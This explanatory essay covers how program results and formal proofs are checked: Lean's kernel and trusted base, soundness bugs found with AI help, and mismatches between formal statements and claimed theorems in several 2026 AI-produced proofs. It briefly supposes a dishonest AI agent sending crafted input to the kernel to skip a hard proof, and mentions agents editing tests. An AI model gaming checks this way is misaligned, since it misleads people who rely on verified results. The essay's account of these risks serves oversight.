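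A checker can also test a program's answer by running the program again on related inputs. Suppose P answers that networks G and H are not *isomorphic*, meaning that no relabelling of the points of one produces the other. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If P's original answer was right, a correct program will answer yes for a shuffled G and no for a shuffled H. If it was wrong, a shuffled G is indistinguishable from a shuffled H, so P's answer will fail to match the checker's pick half the time.

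### What a proof kernel checks

A mathematical proof is also usually easier to check than to find. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or models write proofs in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's *kernel* as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. Other parts of Lean fill in details for the author, but the kernel then checks the completed proof. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

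A correctly working kernel rejects every invalid step, whereas Freivalds' test can miss an error by chance. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a machine-checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. The table uses invented examples to show how a fault in each part could make a wrong program, such as the misread billing function, appear to be proven correct.

| Part of the trusted base | Possible fault |
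|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid step, so someone can "prove" that 120 = 140 |
| Axioms | Someone has added the assumption that the function is always right |
| Definitions | The formal "unit" is 1,000 megabytes and the contract's is 1,024 |
| Theorem statement | The formula charges 8 cents for every unit |
| Compiler and runtime | The kernel's source code is right, but the running program skips a check |
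| Hardware | A memory error changes a result |

Some of these faults are easy to guard against. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, describes a tool called Comparator, which keeps the trusted theorem statement in a separate file from the submitted proof. The user also lists the axioms the proof may use, and the example configuration allows three standard ones. This prevents a producer from passing by weakening the statement or adding an unlisted axiom, just as an agent should be prevented from editing its tests.

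Running the check again on another machine guards against a temporary hardware fault. It would not help if both processors had the same design error, such as the division bug in some early Intel Pentium chips.

### Proof checkers that accepted false proofs

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, which can then be used to prove any other statement. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper from Mario Carneiro's project to verify a Lean checker, Lean's designers wanted a small kernel partly because people kept finding such bugs in Coq, an older system. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel.

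That changed when AI models became good at finding bugs. On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

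*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel left out a check in one place. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one, so it wrongly accepted an expression in the proof that the kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

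Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same input even when their bugs are different. The Collatz case also involved deliberate search. Even if two kernels made independent errors on random proofs, a person or model looking for a proof that both would wrongly accept would not submit proofs at random. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as the official kernel because the checker's developers had copied that part of the design.

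In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson, whose field includes the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several. A researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity model to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, but people found these bugs by looking for them, so they don't show how often a second kernel would catch a false proof that someone was relying on.

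An author is unlikely to trigger any of these bugs by accident, because they all require a program that sends specially constructed material to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally reject it. A dishonest AI agent might do this to avoid writing a difficult proof. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try it without explicit instructions.

Lean's developers responded by adding kernels and proving that some of them work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out bugs that would let the kernel accept a contradiction. It assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

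The official kernel checked this proof, so the new checker's guarantee depends partly on that kernel. This is somewhat circular, but the risk is small because the official kernel would need another soundness bug and the consistency proof would have to exploit it. A mistake in the compiler is a separate risk. To reduce it, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Users can now run a proof through several kernels with one command.

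Faults in the software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's handling of text, not in the kernel's rules, that made a very short "proof" of the theorem appear as checked. Ilunga's team found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Verified software with faults outside the proof

Proofs about ordinary software have the same limits, which researchers measured before language models could write such proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers by generating random programs and looking for differences in the results, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers.

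"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that the bugs random testing found in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered. After CompCert's developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no program that it compiled wrongly. No other compiler in the study had this result. Random testing cannot rule out a rare error, but it had found errors in the comparable parts of every other compiler tested.

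*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues, examined three systems that coordinate several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code, for instance to use the network or save a file. Others were in the specifications, and a few were in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common in systems without proofs.

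In both studies, the proofs held for what they covered. A team that uses verified code still needs ordinary tests of the whole system, particularly where verified code meets unverified code.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone else has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal version in the example covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

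As with specifications for programs, an attempt at a proof would expose this mistake but wouldn't reveal that a true statement was too weak.

The example takes only two lines, and a mathematician who knows Lean would see the problem at once. Other statements take much longer to read. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Lean's main mathematical library doesn't yet include the concepts the statement needs. A reader has to check those definitions to know what the formal statement means.

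In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a general proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside these papers could easily assume that it did. A sign error also led OpenAI to withdraw three of the papers that had no Lean code.

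People can overstate their own proofs in the same way. Prompted by Xena's post, *The Footprint Moved*, from the anonymous website Artificial Wasteland, examined the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one obscure site, but it shows that adding kernels doesn't solve the problem, because kernels check the Lean files and the exaggerations were in the English text.

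### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and their classification is a theorem that lists all of them. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote a complete Lean version in 24 days. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines.

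The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 required a noteworthy departure from the published proof. The most serious was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

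In the experiments on tests, models that saw faulty code often wrote tests that treated the fault as correct. Axiom's agents also worked from faulty material, because they were following the published proof. But the kernel would not accept a step just because it appeared in an article, so the agents and the staff had to find another argument.

The statement of the theorem is harder to check than the proof. Xena reports that the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which about 5,600 contain the important definitions. These include most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. In mid-November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

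That inference works well when a wrong definition leaves a group off the list. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so the statement would be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and no harder to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to rule out that second mistake.

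### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but mathematicians lacked a proof that the quantum version exists as a well-defined theory in four dimensions. OpenAI gave a Lean proof of this to a committee of five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross. In early November 2026, the committee was checking that the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the written proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

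In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that the company first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

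This is the weak-specification problem again, in a case where everyone involved had a strong reason to get the statement right. The producer had supplied both the proof and the theorem it was judged against. The kernel accepted the proof because the weaker theorem was true and the proof of it was valid. People who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory had to notice what was missing and write it down before the computer could resume the checking.

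Many people criticised the committee for keeping the material private while it worked. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that the proof came out on November 10 with a part still missing. On November 25 the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed. Its members still think a short delay is useful, because a proof can then appear with an account of what it establishes, but they want the physics community to set the rules.

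### Valid proofs that don't follow the paper

A Lean proof can be valid even if the informal proof beside it is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a model receives a correct formal statement and an informal proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof of the statement that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate the whole text faithfully, including each step of the argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the informal proof is right, because the model may have repaired or replaced a faulty step.

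Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods, but it doesn't invalidate the Lean proof. Lean's acceptance supports the theorem stated in the Lean file, but it doesn't show that this is the same theorem as the one in the paper.

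Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper. The practical examples are more useful evidence of that risk.

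Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code, is easier to assess because its final statement is short. The statement requires a, b and c to be greater than zero, which avoids the mistake in Xena's example. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of the proof with the papers it cites. The intermediate results did not always match, because some covered only the special case the proof needed and others used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error. One AI agent made each comparison and a second checked it, so the audit has some of the weaknesses of any AI review, but the theorem doesn't depend on the audit.

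Such proofs are so large that outsiders have difficulty checking them. A second check doesn't protect anyone else if only the producer has the computing power to run it. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat proof, but it was too large for the author's computer. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Another Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of running external kernels can't handle a project that large.

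Short statements and better checkers make this much easier to manage. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner recounts that mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche, a checker then only a few weeks old, so they didn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

### Questions that have no formal statement

A proof can settle a question only after someone has stated the question in a formal language. The pricing rule in the billing example has a formula, but whether the two companies meant to exclude trial months depends on what they agreed, which can't be calculated from the formula.

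Many judgments about AI output are of this kind, including the complaints about code quality in METR's study. A team could formalize part of code quality, for example by limiting function length, but someone would have to decide whether the limit captured what the maintainers meant by good code. A producer could also meet the limit by splitting one confusing function into five equally confusing ones.

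Some questions have been stated formally but still can't be answered in practice. In the diamond problem, for example, the verifier could not prove that a correct program's formula matched the step-by-step definition. Better models will be able to answer more of these questions, as the proofs of 2026 suggest, but they can't supply a requirement that nobody has expressed.

After the computer accepted the proof, the Yang–Mills committee had one such question left, whether OpenAI had properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. The committee concluded that OpenAI had not.
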